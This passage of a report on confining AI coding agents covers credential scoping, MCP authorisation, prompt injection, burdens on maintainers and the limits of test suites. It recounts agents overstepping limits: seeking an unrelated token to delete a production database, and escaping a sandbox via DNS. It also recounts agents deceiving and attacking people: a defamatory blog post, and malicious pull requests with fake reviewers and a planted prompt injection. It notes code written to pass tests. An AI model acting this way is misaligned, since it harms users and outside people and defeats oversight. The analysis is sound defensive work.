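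If an agent can read a file containing a token and contact the service that issued it, the agent can do everything the token permits, even if the token was not intended for it. The agent can therefore do everything the sandbox allows directly, plus everything permitted by the tokens it can read for services it can contact, regardless of how the task is described.

If the agent can read a token, it can also send it elsewhere, perhaps by a route nobody thought to block. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report that an OpenAI research agent got out of a training sandbox through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, because the network filter did not cover DNS.

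### Short-lived, narrow and brokered credentials

Companies can limit the damage by changing how long a token lasts, what it permits or who holds it. These measures address different dangers:

| Type of credential | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | Use of an old token left in a file | Any permitted action before the token expires |
| Narrow | Actions on other resources, or of other kinds | Any harmful action inside the narrow scope |
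| Brokered | Reading, copying or leaking the real credential | Any harmful request that the broker forwards |

Short token lifetimes help most with forgotten tokens. They help little with a token in current use, because an agent can make a destructive call in seconds. Narrow scope limits what a token can do throughout the job, but someone has to decide in advance what the job will need, and the service has to offer a scope that fits. If the narrowest scope available covers a whole project, a token issued for one small operation will also permit every other operation in that project.

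A brokered credential stays outside the sandbox, as in Anthropic's proxy for code hosting. Ghosh's *Tracekit Box* does the same for other services. The agent sees only a placeholder, which the system replaces with the real credential in requests to approved services. If the placeholder appears in other traffic the system inspects, the system blocks it. The system also leaves common types of credential file out of the agent's copy of the repository, so the agent is less likely to receive an old key with the source code.

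Ghosh, who built the system, also reports its tests, and no outsider has evaluated this first version. Like other sandboxes, the system does not check what the agent sends to an approved service, so if the key permits deletion, the agent can still ask the service to delete something. To prevent that, the broker must also examine each request, as Anthropic's proxy does.

### Why ordinary work reaches production

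A developer could avoid these problems by keeping live credentials away from the agent. This works for the billing job as long as the failing test reproduces the fault. But some faults depend on conditions that exist only in production. The extra cent might appear only for customers who combined two discounts before last year's tax change, and the test data may not include such a customer. To find the cause, the agent needs to see live records or logs, though a copy with the names removed may be enough if it preserves whatever triggers the fault.

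An agent can often debug with read access alone, so a company can give it a read-only token. A migration needs write access because it changes the structure of a database that already holds data, for example by splitting one column of prices into an amount and a discount. The agent can write the migration and test it on a copy, but the migration has no effect until someone runs it on the live database. Deployment, which puts new code into service, also changes the systems that customers use.

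A person can carry out these last steps, which keeps the agent's part of the work bounded. Companies have reason not to require this, because it brings back the delays they bought the agent to remove. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy, from completing lines of code to starting work unprompted. At level 3, the agent runs commands and installs packages under supervision, and its actions can affect the developer's machine, the build server and connected services. At level 4, a person approves only the finished outcome, and the agent's actions can also affect shared infrastructure and production.

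Staging, a test copy of the live system, is meant to allow realistic work at low risk. To be useful, it must closely resemble production, with the same programs, the same commands and similar names, but this also makes the two easy to confuse. In «База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), published in July on a Russian security news site, Antipov (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one, and that backups had saved only part of the data.

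### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that provides software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 it lost its production database. Its founder, Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted on X.

According to this account, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, unaware that it could also delete volumes. The agent made one call to Railway's API, the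 interface through which programs control the service. The call deleted the live volume and the backups Railway stored in it. It took nine seconds, and the API required no confirmation.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

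Accounts differ on the task and on how the agent got the token. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS had given the agent the token for an infrastructure job, and that the agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources". Crane mentions no such instruction in the post and says the agent found the token by itself. Crane's post is the more direct source, and Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, also writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on the company's blog that the agent found the token on the user's machine.

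Railway also confirms the deletion call and the lack of any delay. Only the founder's account supports the details about the staging task, the credential mismatch and the rules the agent was supposed to follow. Crane was in the middle of an emergency, blamed two suppliers and had already contacted lawyers. This doesn't make the account false, but a complete log of the session would be better evidence.

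Much of the press coverage centred on what the agent wrote when Crane asked it to explain itself. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had broken a rule against unrequested destructive actions. Crane called this a confession. A log could confirm some of it, such as whether the agent read Railway's documentation first. But a language model asked for its reasons produces a plausible explanation after the fact, which may not match what led to the action. The agent's claim that it "guessed" is therefore weak evidence of why it acted. Anthropic gave the same reason when it withdrew its first verdict on Mythos 5.

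### Conflicting reports on recovery

Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered, mostly because they describe different stages of the incident. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS was running on the old backup with large gaps. Techzine describes this stage when it reports that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* apparently does too. It is an AI-generated summary that mentions significant data loss but no recovery.

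On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the data as restored "apparently in full". Three days later, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) cited both Crane and Railway as saying it had been restored. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. The agent's call had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel, so the founder's statement that they were gone matched what PocketOS could see at the time.

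Railway probably recovered the deleted data eventually, though no outside party appears to have checked whether the recovery was complete. The deletion was still disruptive, because PocketOS could not start the recovery itself, and for about three days neither it nor its customers knew whether the records still existed.

### Agent, token or infrastructure

Several people and companies could have prevented the loss or made it much smaller:

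| Change | Who could have made it | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports the mismatch and stops | Cursor and Anthropic | No deletion |
| The token is not in a file the agent can read | PocketOS | No deletion by this route |
| The token permits only changes to domains | Railway | The API refuses the call |
| The API holds deletions for 48 hours | Railway | A short outage, then PocketOS cancels the deletion |
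| Recent backups sit outside the volume, within the customer's reach | Railway or PocketOS | A longer outage, then a restore |

Any one of these changes might have been enough, so it is more useful to ask what each party got wrong than to give each a percentage of the blame.

The agent fell short of even moderate alignment. The mismatch was a reason to stop and report. Its belief that the volume belonged to staging might have been an honest mistake, and deleting things in staging is often harmless. Its search for another token is harder to excuse, because it was looking for powers that its task had not given it. Abdelwahab stresses the agent's conduct, noting that it had not been told to delete a database and that agents tend to drift from what people asked. Railway had an interest in stressing this, but the description fits the facts that both sides accept.

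Crane and Railway disagree less about token design than they seem to, because Railway did offer narrower tokens but apparently not the kind Crane needed. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so that each one was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. The token in this case had account-wide access, the broadest kind, and Railway concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice clear. But Railway's options mostly limit where a token works, not which operations it permits. If Crane had made a project token for managing production domains, it might still have been able to delete the production volume.

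Some Railway users put more of the fault on PocketOS. A user called sungkhum raised the case on Railway's forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and one reply said that others should be fine as long as they did not keep a production key in a random file. This is sound advice, but following it requires customers to know what every stored key can do, and PocketOS's founder had thought this one was a domain key. Users in the same thread also asked for keys with narrower powers.

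The infrastructure determined how much damage a wrong call could do. Crane considers Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's because they exposed every customer with live data on the platform. In Railway's defence, its API carried out a valid request at once, as automated deployment scripts had always relied on it to do. But Railway's control panel already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, so the company had recognised the danger for people clicking a button and left programs without the same protection. It has since extended the delay to the API and to the backups, which need to be beyond the reach of whatever can destroy the original.

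Techzine concludes that rules in a prompt are not enforceable controls, and the founder argues the same. The sequence of events supports them, assuming the rules were in place, as Crane says. A tired employee or a faulty script could have made the same call as the agent, with the same result, and Railway's changes help against all three. The agent's conduct still matters, because those changes do not protect a company whose data is with another provider. An agent that searches for tokens there may find a working one just as quickly.

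## The Model Context Protocol and the reach of connected tools

The PocketOS agent had to search for the token that let it act beyond its task, but developers also give agents access to outside services on purpose, by connecting tools. A tool is an operation the model can request by name, such as searching an issue tracker or posting to a chat channel. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools offered by outside programs. Each connection may be reasonable on its own, but together they can let an agent do far more than its task requires.

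### From the host to the server and back

The Model Context Protocol (2026) overview describes three participants. The host is the application that runs the agent, such as Claude Code, and is roughly what earlier sections called the harness. A server is a program that offers tools, whether it runs on the developer's laptop or in a company's data centre. A client is the part of the host that connects to one server.

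Suppose a customer has reported the extra cent in the company's issue tracker, and the developer connects the billing agent to the tracker so it can read the report.

1. The host creates a client for the tracker's server. The client can ask which versions and features the server supports.
2. The client requests a list of tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies the inputs. A tool called "get_issue" might have the description "Fetch an issue and its comments" and take an issue number.
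3. The host combines the lists from all its servers into one registry and shows it to the model.
4. The model chooses a tool and writes a call with the issue number. The host may ask the developer to approve it.
5. The client sends the call to the server, which fetches the issue and returns the text or an error message.
6. The host passes the result to the model, which decides what to do next.

The model chooses tools largely from their descriptions, which the server's author writes. A server can also attach annotations, short labels that mark a tool as, for example, only reading data or possibly destroying it. The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) requires hosts to treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a server could label a deletion tool as read-only. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool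 call.

A server can add a tool during a job and notify the host, which then normally fetches the new list and offers the tool to the model. The stricter definition of a bounded system given earlier requires someone to fix the available tools in advance, so a host that accepts new tools automatically does not meet it, even if the developer's request stays the same.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026), and the Linux Foundation now houses it in its Agentic AI Foundation. The November 2025 release made working groups and interest groups a formal part of the protocol's governance (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The Agentic AI Foundation previewed the current version of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, in *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026). That version's main change was to make the protocol stateless, so that each request contains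 what the server needs to process it and the server does not have to remember a session. In *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Anthropic reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

### Where authorisation happens

Authorisation is optional in MCP. For servers reached over the web, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out a procedure based on OAuth, a common standard for giving one application limited access to an account on another. The client first contacts the server without a token. The server rejects this request and can list the scopes, or permissions, the client needs. The host then opens a browser page where the developer signs in and agrees, and an authorisation server issues a token that the client attaches to every later request.

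An MCP server must reject tokens issued for any other server, so a token stolen from the tracker's server should not work on the chat system's server.

Permissions can build up during a job. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope. The client should then request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one. This saves the developer from repeatedly granting the same access, but a long job can end with a token that permits everything the agent needed at any point.

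Instead of using this procedure, local servers take credentials from their environment, often keys already stored on the developer's machine. A local server runs with the permissions of the user's account (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*), and, as noted earlier, Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not confine it. So even if the sandbox stops an agent's own commands from reading a folder, the agent may be able to read it through a local server.

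The protocol covers only part of the path from the developer to the data. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes a typical deployment as a chain that also includes the databases and services behind each server. The tracker's server needs its own access to the tracker, and that access limits what the server's tools can do. At the developer's end, the host decides which servers to connect and when to ask for consent. None of these checks determines whether the billing fix requires the call.

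### Three connections to the billing agent

Suppose the developer also connects the agent to the company's chat system, to check whether anyone has seen the fault before, and to its cloud account, to read the production logs.

| Connection | What it adds alone | What it adds in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker | Reading customers' reports; commenting on, editing and closing issues | Text written by customers can influence changes to code and cloud systems |
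| Chat system | Reading colleagues' messages; posting to channels | Code, logs and customers' details can reach anyone in a channel |
| Cloud account | Reading logs and live records; changing or deleting running systems | A remark in an issue or a chat message can lead to a change in production |

The number of possible routes grows faster than the number of connections. If an agent can read from and write to *n* systems, it can carry material from one to another in

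*n*(*n* − 1)

ways. With only the repository, there are none. Adding the tracker creates two, adding the chat system brings the total to six, and adding the cloud account brings it to twelve. Most of these are harmless, such as copying an issue number into a commit message. But someone who approves the cloud connection by thinking only about the cloud account will overlook the six routes it adds between that account and the other three systems.

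Removing write access helps a great deal. If the agent can read all four systems but write only to the repository, three routes remain, all leading into work the developer will review. But even a read-only call sends its inputs to whoever runs the server, so searching an outside company's database for a customer's name discloses that name.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should see neither the whole conversation nor what other servers are doing. But the model receives results from all the servers and can copy a line from a customer's record into a chat message. The chat server then receives a valid request to post some text and cannot determine where the text came from. A March post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) therefore describes risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server".

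With these connections the billing job is no longer strictly bounded, even though the developer still wants the same two-line fix. If the agent only needs the customer's report, the developer could paste the text into the request instead of connecting any tools.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's request, the files it opens and the results of its tool calls as text. It cannot reliably distinguish the developer's instructions from sentences in those files that look like instructions. In a prompt injection, the agent follows such a sentence. The attacker does not need access to the developer's machine and only has to put text where the agent will read it, which a customer can do by filing an issue.

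Moderate alignment offers limited protection against injected instructions. An agent that reliably follows instructions may carry out an injected one in good faith because it has mistaken who gave it. Its log would record that it followed the instruction and reported the result truthfully.

The Model Context Protocol post uses a test devised by the software developer Simon Willison, who calls the following combination the "lethal trifecta":

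- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside

If an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out, an attacker who controls one piece of that content may be able to make the agent read the data and send it out. Without private data, there is little worth stealing. An agent that reads only trusted text may still leak something by mistake, but an outsider has no way to direct it. Without an outward channel, the agent cannot send the data anywhere.

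The billing agent has none of these problems if it works on a copy of the code in a sealed sandbox and reads only what colleagues wrote. With the three connections, it has all three elements: customers can write issues, the cloud account holds invoices, and the tracker may let the agent post replies that customers can see. No single connection obviously supplies all three, so a developer who considers the connections one at a time may not notice the combination.

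The post also reports that researchers demonstrated such an attack using a calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's machine. The attack depended on the code tool, which would have been just as dangerous if built into the host. Almost every coding agent has such a tool because it has to run tests. MCP makes the dangerous combination easier to assemble, but it is not the source of the problem. For a coding agent, limits on outbound network access matter at least as much as the choice of servers.

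Willison's test covers data theft, but other kinds of harm can require fewer conditions. An injected instruction to delete a storage volume needs only untrusted text and a tool that can delete the volume, without access to private data or a way to send data out. A company that uses the test to approve connections should therefore also check which tools can make changes that are hard to undo.

The host can reduce the risk by tracking what the agent has read. Once untrusted text enters a session, the host can require approval for any action that might send data out, or block such actions if the agent has also read private data. To do this, it must know which tools read private data, which return untrusted text and which communicate outside. The existing annotations cover this only in part, and five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March. The post warns that labels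 are no substitute for network controls or a sandbox where a company needs a guarantee. The billing job begins with a customer's report, though, so the session would count as exposed from the start, and the constant prompts would risk approval fatigue.

### Which tools developers install

The largest study of these tools so far is by Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, from the UK AI Security Institute. It covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, found mainly on the code-hosting site GitHub and created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools in three ways:

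- Effect: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent.
- Generality: narrow tools work in a constrained setting, such as one company's service, while general-purpose tools open up an unconstrained one, such as the web or a whole computer.
- Field of work: the model matched each tool to a task in a US government database of occupations.

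Stein added monthly download counts from PyPI and npm to estimate use. Over the whole period, the tools developers downloaded differed markedly from the tools people published.

| Type | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | 67% | 90% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |
| General-purpose | 14% | 45% |

The share of action tools in monthly downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, especially those that control a browser or a desktop, drove much of this rise, and their share grew from 41% to 50%. Servers that can act accounted for 94% of general-purpose server downloads.

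This matters for bounded tasks because most of the standard examples come from software work, where tools are also most concentrated and more and more of them can make changes. A developer can list what a narrow tool does, but what a browser tool can do depends on which sites it can open and which accounts are signed in. If the billing agent controls a browser in which the developer is logged in to the cloud account, it may be able to use that account without a separate connection.

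The figures measure what developers install, not what agents do. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading and nine for acting, and agents only use it to read, this method still counts nine-tenths of its use as action. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every day adds a download each time, while servers hosted on the web and connectors built into chatbots mostly go uncounted. Stein accepts that the data may mainly show which tools developers are trying out.

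The classification is also less reliable for a tool's generality than for its effect. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools by effect, and 81% of their labels matched the model's. For generality, six experts agreed with the model 72% of the time, and their agreement with one another was only fair. The shift towards action is therefore better supported than the smaller rise in general-purpose tools. Neither result shows how often an agent changed anything, or whether a person had approved the change.

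### One interface for permissions and logs

MCP gives companies one form of request to control. Without a common protocol, agents would still connect to trackers and cloud accounts, but through scripts and private integrations that each handle permissions differently. Since July, MCP requests sent over the web have had to state the method and the tool's name in a header, a labelled line that network equipment can read without opening the message itself. A gateway, which is a checkpoint between agents and servers, can use that header to authorise calls, according to the project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A company could allow "get_issue" for every agent, refuse any tool that deletes storage, and record each call in the same format.

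Servers can narrow access further. They may list only the tools that the caller's token permits, so the model never receives the others. They can also pause a call to ask the user for confirmation. In the release post, a manager at the database company Supabase says its tools could now do this before, for example, running a query that would delete data. Tabata adds that companies can use their existing identity systems, because MCP's authorisation relies on established standards.

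A narrow server might have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Railway's tokens apparently could not be limited to changing web domains, but a server holding such a token could have offered the agent only a tool for changing domains. This works only if the agent cannot read the server's token.

Companies do not always use the controls they have. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its tools, but the March post reports that only about 17% of users turn it on. A gateway also misses servers that run on a developer's own machine and communicate with the host directly. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some of those servers were missing from the company's central inventory. The vendor's customers may not be typical, but a company cannot set permissions for a server or log its calls if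 it does not know the server exists.

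## Agents that write to maintainers, colleagues and outside services

The billing agent can write to people through the issue tracker and chat system connected to it. A message can have large effects without changing any file or database, depending on what its readers believe and do.

### What a message can change

Suppose the agent traces the extra cent to the date library, which puts some discounts on the wrong day. The library is open source, so anyone can read its code and propose changes. Its maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide which changes to accept. During the repair, the agent might write any of these messages:

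| Message | What the reader may come to believe | Work it creates | Decision it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue report to the library's maintainers | The library has a fault | Reproducing the fault | Whether to delay a release |
| Pull request (a proposed change to the code) | The change is correct and somebody has tested it | Reading, testing and replying | Whether to merge the change |
| Reply to a reviewer | The agent has dealt with the reviewer's objection | Another round of reading | Whether to drop the objection |
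| Post in the company chat | The fault is fixed, or affects certain customers | Colleagues check their own systems | Whether to pause invoicing |
| Support ticket to the cloud provider | The provider's service has failed | An investigation by support staff | Whether to change the account or pay a refund |

Even an accurate message can take up a lot of the recipient's time. An issue report can occupy a maintainer for an evening, and if it is mistaken, it can send several people looking for a fault that does not exist.

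### Why a message differs from a file edit

Unlike the developer, the library's maintainers did not choose to give the agent the billing job or accept the risk of a poor patch. They don't know what the task or its limits were, and the developer's sandbox and version history don't protect them.

Unlike a patch, a message can take effect as soon as someone reads it. If an agent mistakenly tells the finance team that every invoice is wrong, the team may phone customers before a correction arrives, and deleting the message won't undo those calls.

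Readers also judge a message partly by its sender. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plausible contribution once took knowledge of the project and sustained effort, which limited how many arrived. It also quotes a mentor who used to see from the mistakes in a newcomer's patch what had confused them, and who complains that language models now hide this. A maintainer who does not know that an AI wrote a patch may spend an hour on feedback meant to teach a human newcomer.

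### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Willison (2026) notes that it responded to an issue labelled "Good first issue" for a possible minor speedup. Projects use this label to attract newcomers, so even a correct patch from an agent can defeat part of the issue's purpose by taking away a newcomer's chance to contribute.

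Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer who closed the request, explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop who can show that they understand any new code. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. The agent had researched his past contributions and personal information, and presented some invented details as fact. It later apologised, but continued to submit code to other projects.

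The agent ran on OpenClaw. Its operator later came forward anonymously, denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up, and said they had given the agent very little guidance. When the agent mentioned a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". A file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right.

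Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. His best evidence is a record of activity that continued day and night for 59 hours, with the post appearing eight hours in. But the operator could still have told the agent to write it, and nobody has verified the operator's account. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical about such agents in general, noting that humans had produced much of the supposed AI activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

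The operator had run the agent in a virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh, regardless of who decided on the attack. The post stayed online after the apology. According to Shambaugh, a reporter at the news site Ars Technica then used AI on a story about the dispute and published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never said. The site retracted the article, but by then it had given readers a second false account.

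If the agent did act alone, it violated the requirement to stop when blocked. A closed pull request is a clear refusal, and the agent treated the person who refused as the obstacle.

### Fake reviewers in a government test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a more serious case in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. The agents had live internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests.

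Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the total makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was.

Willison reproduces a timeline of that effort from AISI's technical paper, and it lasted about a day and a half:

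1. The agent searched GitHub for words related to its exercise and found a real project, which it apparently took to be part of the test.
2. It opened a pull request that claimed to fix a crash but contained malicious code.
3. It emailed both maintainers under invented identities, and it planted a prompt injection for any coding agent that read the project's issues.
4. A suspicious outsider ran the code in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly gained access. The outsider then warned publicly that the request contained malware.
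5. The agent denied this. It used a second account to post a supposedly independent review in its own favour, timed a few minutes later so that the two comments would not look coordinated.

According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent also replaced the malicious code with a new variant and claimed it had corrected an accident. A maintainer refused to approve the change. AISI's security staff noticed this only because the agent had used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

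AISI found no resulting harm and warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. The task was an attack, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Willison finds the result entirely unsurprising given the open network and the lack of classifiers. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but AISI observed similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

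It is also unclear what the agent took to be real. In reasoning quoted by iTnews, the agent judged it "more likely" that GitHub was genuine, yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI declined Scientific American's interview requests but intends to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident. For now, almost all the evidence comes from the organisation that ran the test.

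The episode therefore can't show how often a billing agent would deceive anyone, but it is more informative about confinement. No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox, and the one that did the most used accounts, pull requests, review comments and emails, which are all part of ordinary coding work. AISI concedes that in several cases the difference between failure and success was human vigilance, not a technical barrier.

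### The load on maintainers

That vigilance takes time, which many maintainers lack. Afroz and colleagues compare the growing volume of AI-generated contributions to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by overwhelming it with requests. They used over two million pull requests and issues from 294 widely used projects to estimate what would have happened in 2025 if earlier patterns had continued. Projects received more pull requests than estimated and merged a smaller share of them. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18.18% below the estimate. The method cannot isolate AI as the cause, since the differences would also reflect anything else that changed in 2025.

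In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. They found 1,786, of which maintainers merged fewer than 1%. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed roughly level. Only 76 repositories had any, and two of those accounted for about 42% of the total. The count is a lower bound because many maintainers close poor requests without labelling them. Some of the marked requests may be the work of inexperienced people rather than AI.

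Some projects have restricted contributions. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026, after six years. AI-generated reports had reduced the share of valid reports from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to disclose AI use and understand their code, and penalises low-effort submissions. The Linux kernel project moved duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports off its private security list. Afroz and colleagues worry that such measures also keep out the newcomers who would eventually replace today's maintainers.

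More projects accept AI-assisted contributions with conditions than refuse them outright. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found AI policies in 118 repositories. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human oversight. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), which covers 281 policies, found that 48.8% required disclosure, but projects had no common way to disclose AI use. Half of the 92 dedicated policy files it tracked had changed since they were created.

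Other evidence suggests that projects can benefit from agents, mostly on small, well-defined jobs. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 pull requests by agents and found that 28.3% merged instantly. When a reviewer asked for revisions, the agents often failed and sometimes abandoned the pull request, wasting the reviewer's effort. An instant merge is also an imperfect sign of benefit, because many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, according to research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026).

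AI can also help maintainers review the contributions they receive. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that GitHub's Copilot reviewer reduced the mental effort maintainers spent on reviewing. Contributors sent more pull requests for a few months, but then fewer than in comparable projects without the reviewer. They also delegated more of their pull requests to agents, and more pull requests failed. A project can therefore save reviewers' time but lose some of its human contributors.

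### Drafts, labels, named senders and approved recipients

A company can keep an agent's messages within the bounds of its task by letting it write only drafts, which a person must send. This slows the work. An agent that could have answered a reviewer at midnight has to wait until morning, and a long exchange requires approval at every turn, which creates a risk of approval fatigue, as with shell commands. A draft stage might have stopped the attack on Shambaugh if the operator had read the drafts, but this operator had told the agent not to ask.

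An agent can disclose AI authorship in a line of text without interrupting its work. Disclosure helps readers decide how closely to check a message, but it doesn't reduce the checking, and it gives no protection against an agent or user who leaves the label out. Among the flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues examined, 13.9% disclosed AI use at the outset and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Contributors may have reason not to disclose. Maintainers flagged or closed 117 requests with no explanation except that they looked AI-generated, so an honest label could keep a sound patch from being reviewed. A harness that adds the label automatically removes the temptation to omit it, at least for the messages it sends.

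A named human sender gives the reader someone to question and hold responsible. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners experienced in code review and found that they would not reject a change only because an AI wrote it. They wanted a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence of testing and a person who would respond and maintain the code after it was merged. These were stated preferences, and overworked reviewers may be less patient in practice. Requiring a named sender also limits an agent's output to what that person has time to understand, which removes much of the gain from running several agents at once. If the sender signs without reading, the name misleads people more than an anonymous account would.

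The harness can enforce a list of approved recipients without anyone reading the messages, by refusing to send them to anybody else. The list has to be more precise than a list of permitted websites, because GitHub hosts both the packages an agent downloads and strangers' projects. The list also blocks some useful messages. The billing agent could not tell the date library's maintainers about the fault, so they would go on distributing the faulty code. Colleagues on the list would still receive whatever the agent wrote, including its mistakes.

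For the billing job, the agent could post labelled updates to its own team's channel and prepare a draft for the library's maintainers. The developer would check that the fault is real and send the report under their own name. This might take the developer twenty minutes, but a false report could take up far more of the maintainers' time.

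## What passing tests shows about code

When the agent returns the billing fix, the developer receives a few changed lines and a report that every test passed. The report matters because a developer who had to work out the right charge by hand for every kind of invoice would gain little from using an agent. Whether people can see the faults in bounded work therefore depends largely on what a passed test proves.

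### How a test suite judges a change

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, judges code changes in the standard way, by running tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem comes with two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass on the repaired code. The other set, the regression tests, passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, to show that the change has not broken anything those tests cover. A change succeeds only if it passes both sets.

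Suppose a suite has inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with expected results *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and the program computes a function *f*. A full pass shows that

*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for *i* = 1, …, *n*

and nothing about any other input. It also doesn't show that the expected results are right, since they are only what the test's author thought the program should return. Developers usually infer more than this, and often reasonably. Code that follows a general rule and works on several varied inputs will probably work on similar ones. The inference is much weaker if the code's author was aiming at the tests and not at the rule.

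Suppose the company in the billing job rounds each charge to the nearest cent, with exact half cents going down in the customer's favour. The old code rounds half cents up, so it charges a cent too much for a $10.10 item with a 25% discount. The agent rewrites the function to drop any fraction of a cent.

| Price less 25% | Exact amount | Correct charge | Old code | New code | In the test suite? |
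|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $15.0000 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 | Yes |
| $9.99 | $7.4925 | $7.49 | $7.49 | $7.49 | Yes |
| $10.10 | $7.5750 | $7.57 | $7.58 | $7.57 | Yes |
| $10.25 | $7.6875 | $7.69 | $7.69 | $7.68 | No |

Every test now passes, but the company undercharges for the $10.25 item. With a 25% discount, the exact amount ends in zero, a quarter, a half or three-quarters of a cent, each for one price in four. The agent corrected the old code's error on the halves but introduced one on the three-quarters. The new code is therefore wrong for just as many prices as the old code, although the test report shows only an improvement.

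Tests can miss faults or reject correct work, and an agent can write code that satisfies the tests instead of the request. These problems have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

### Faults that tests miss

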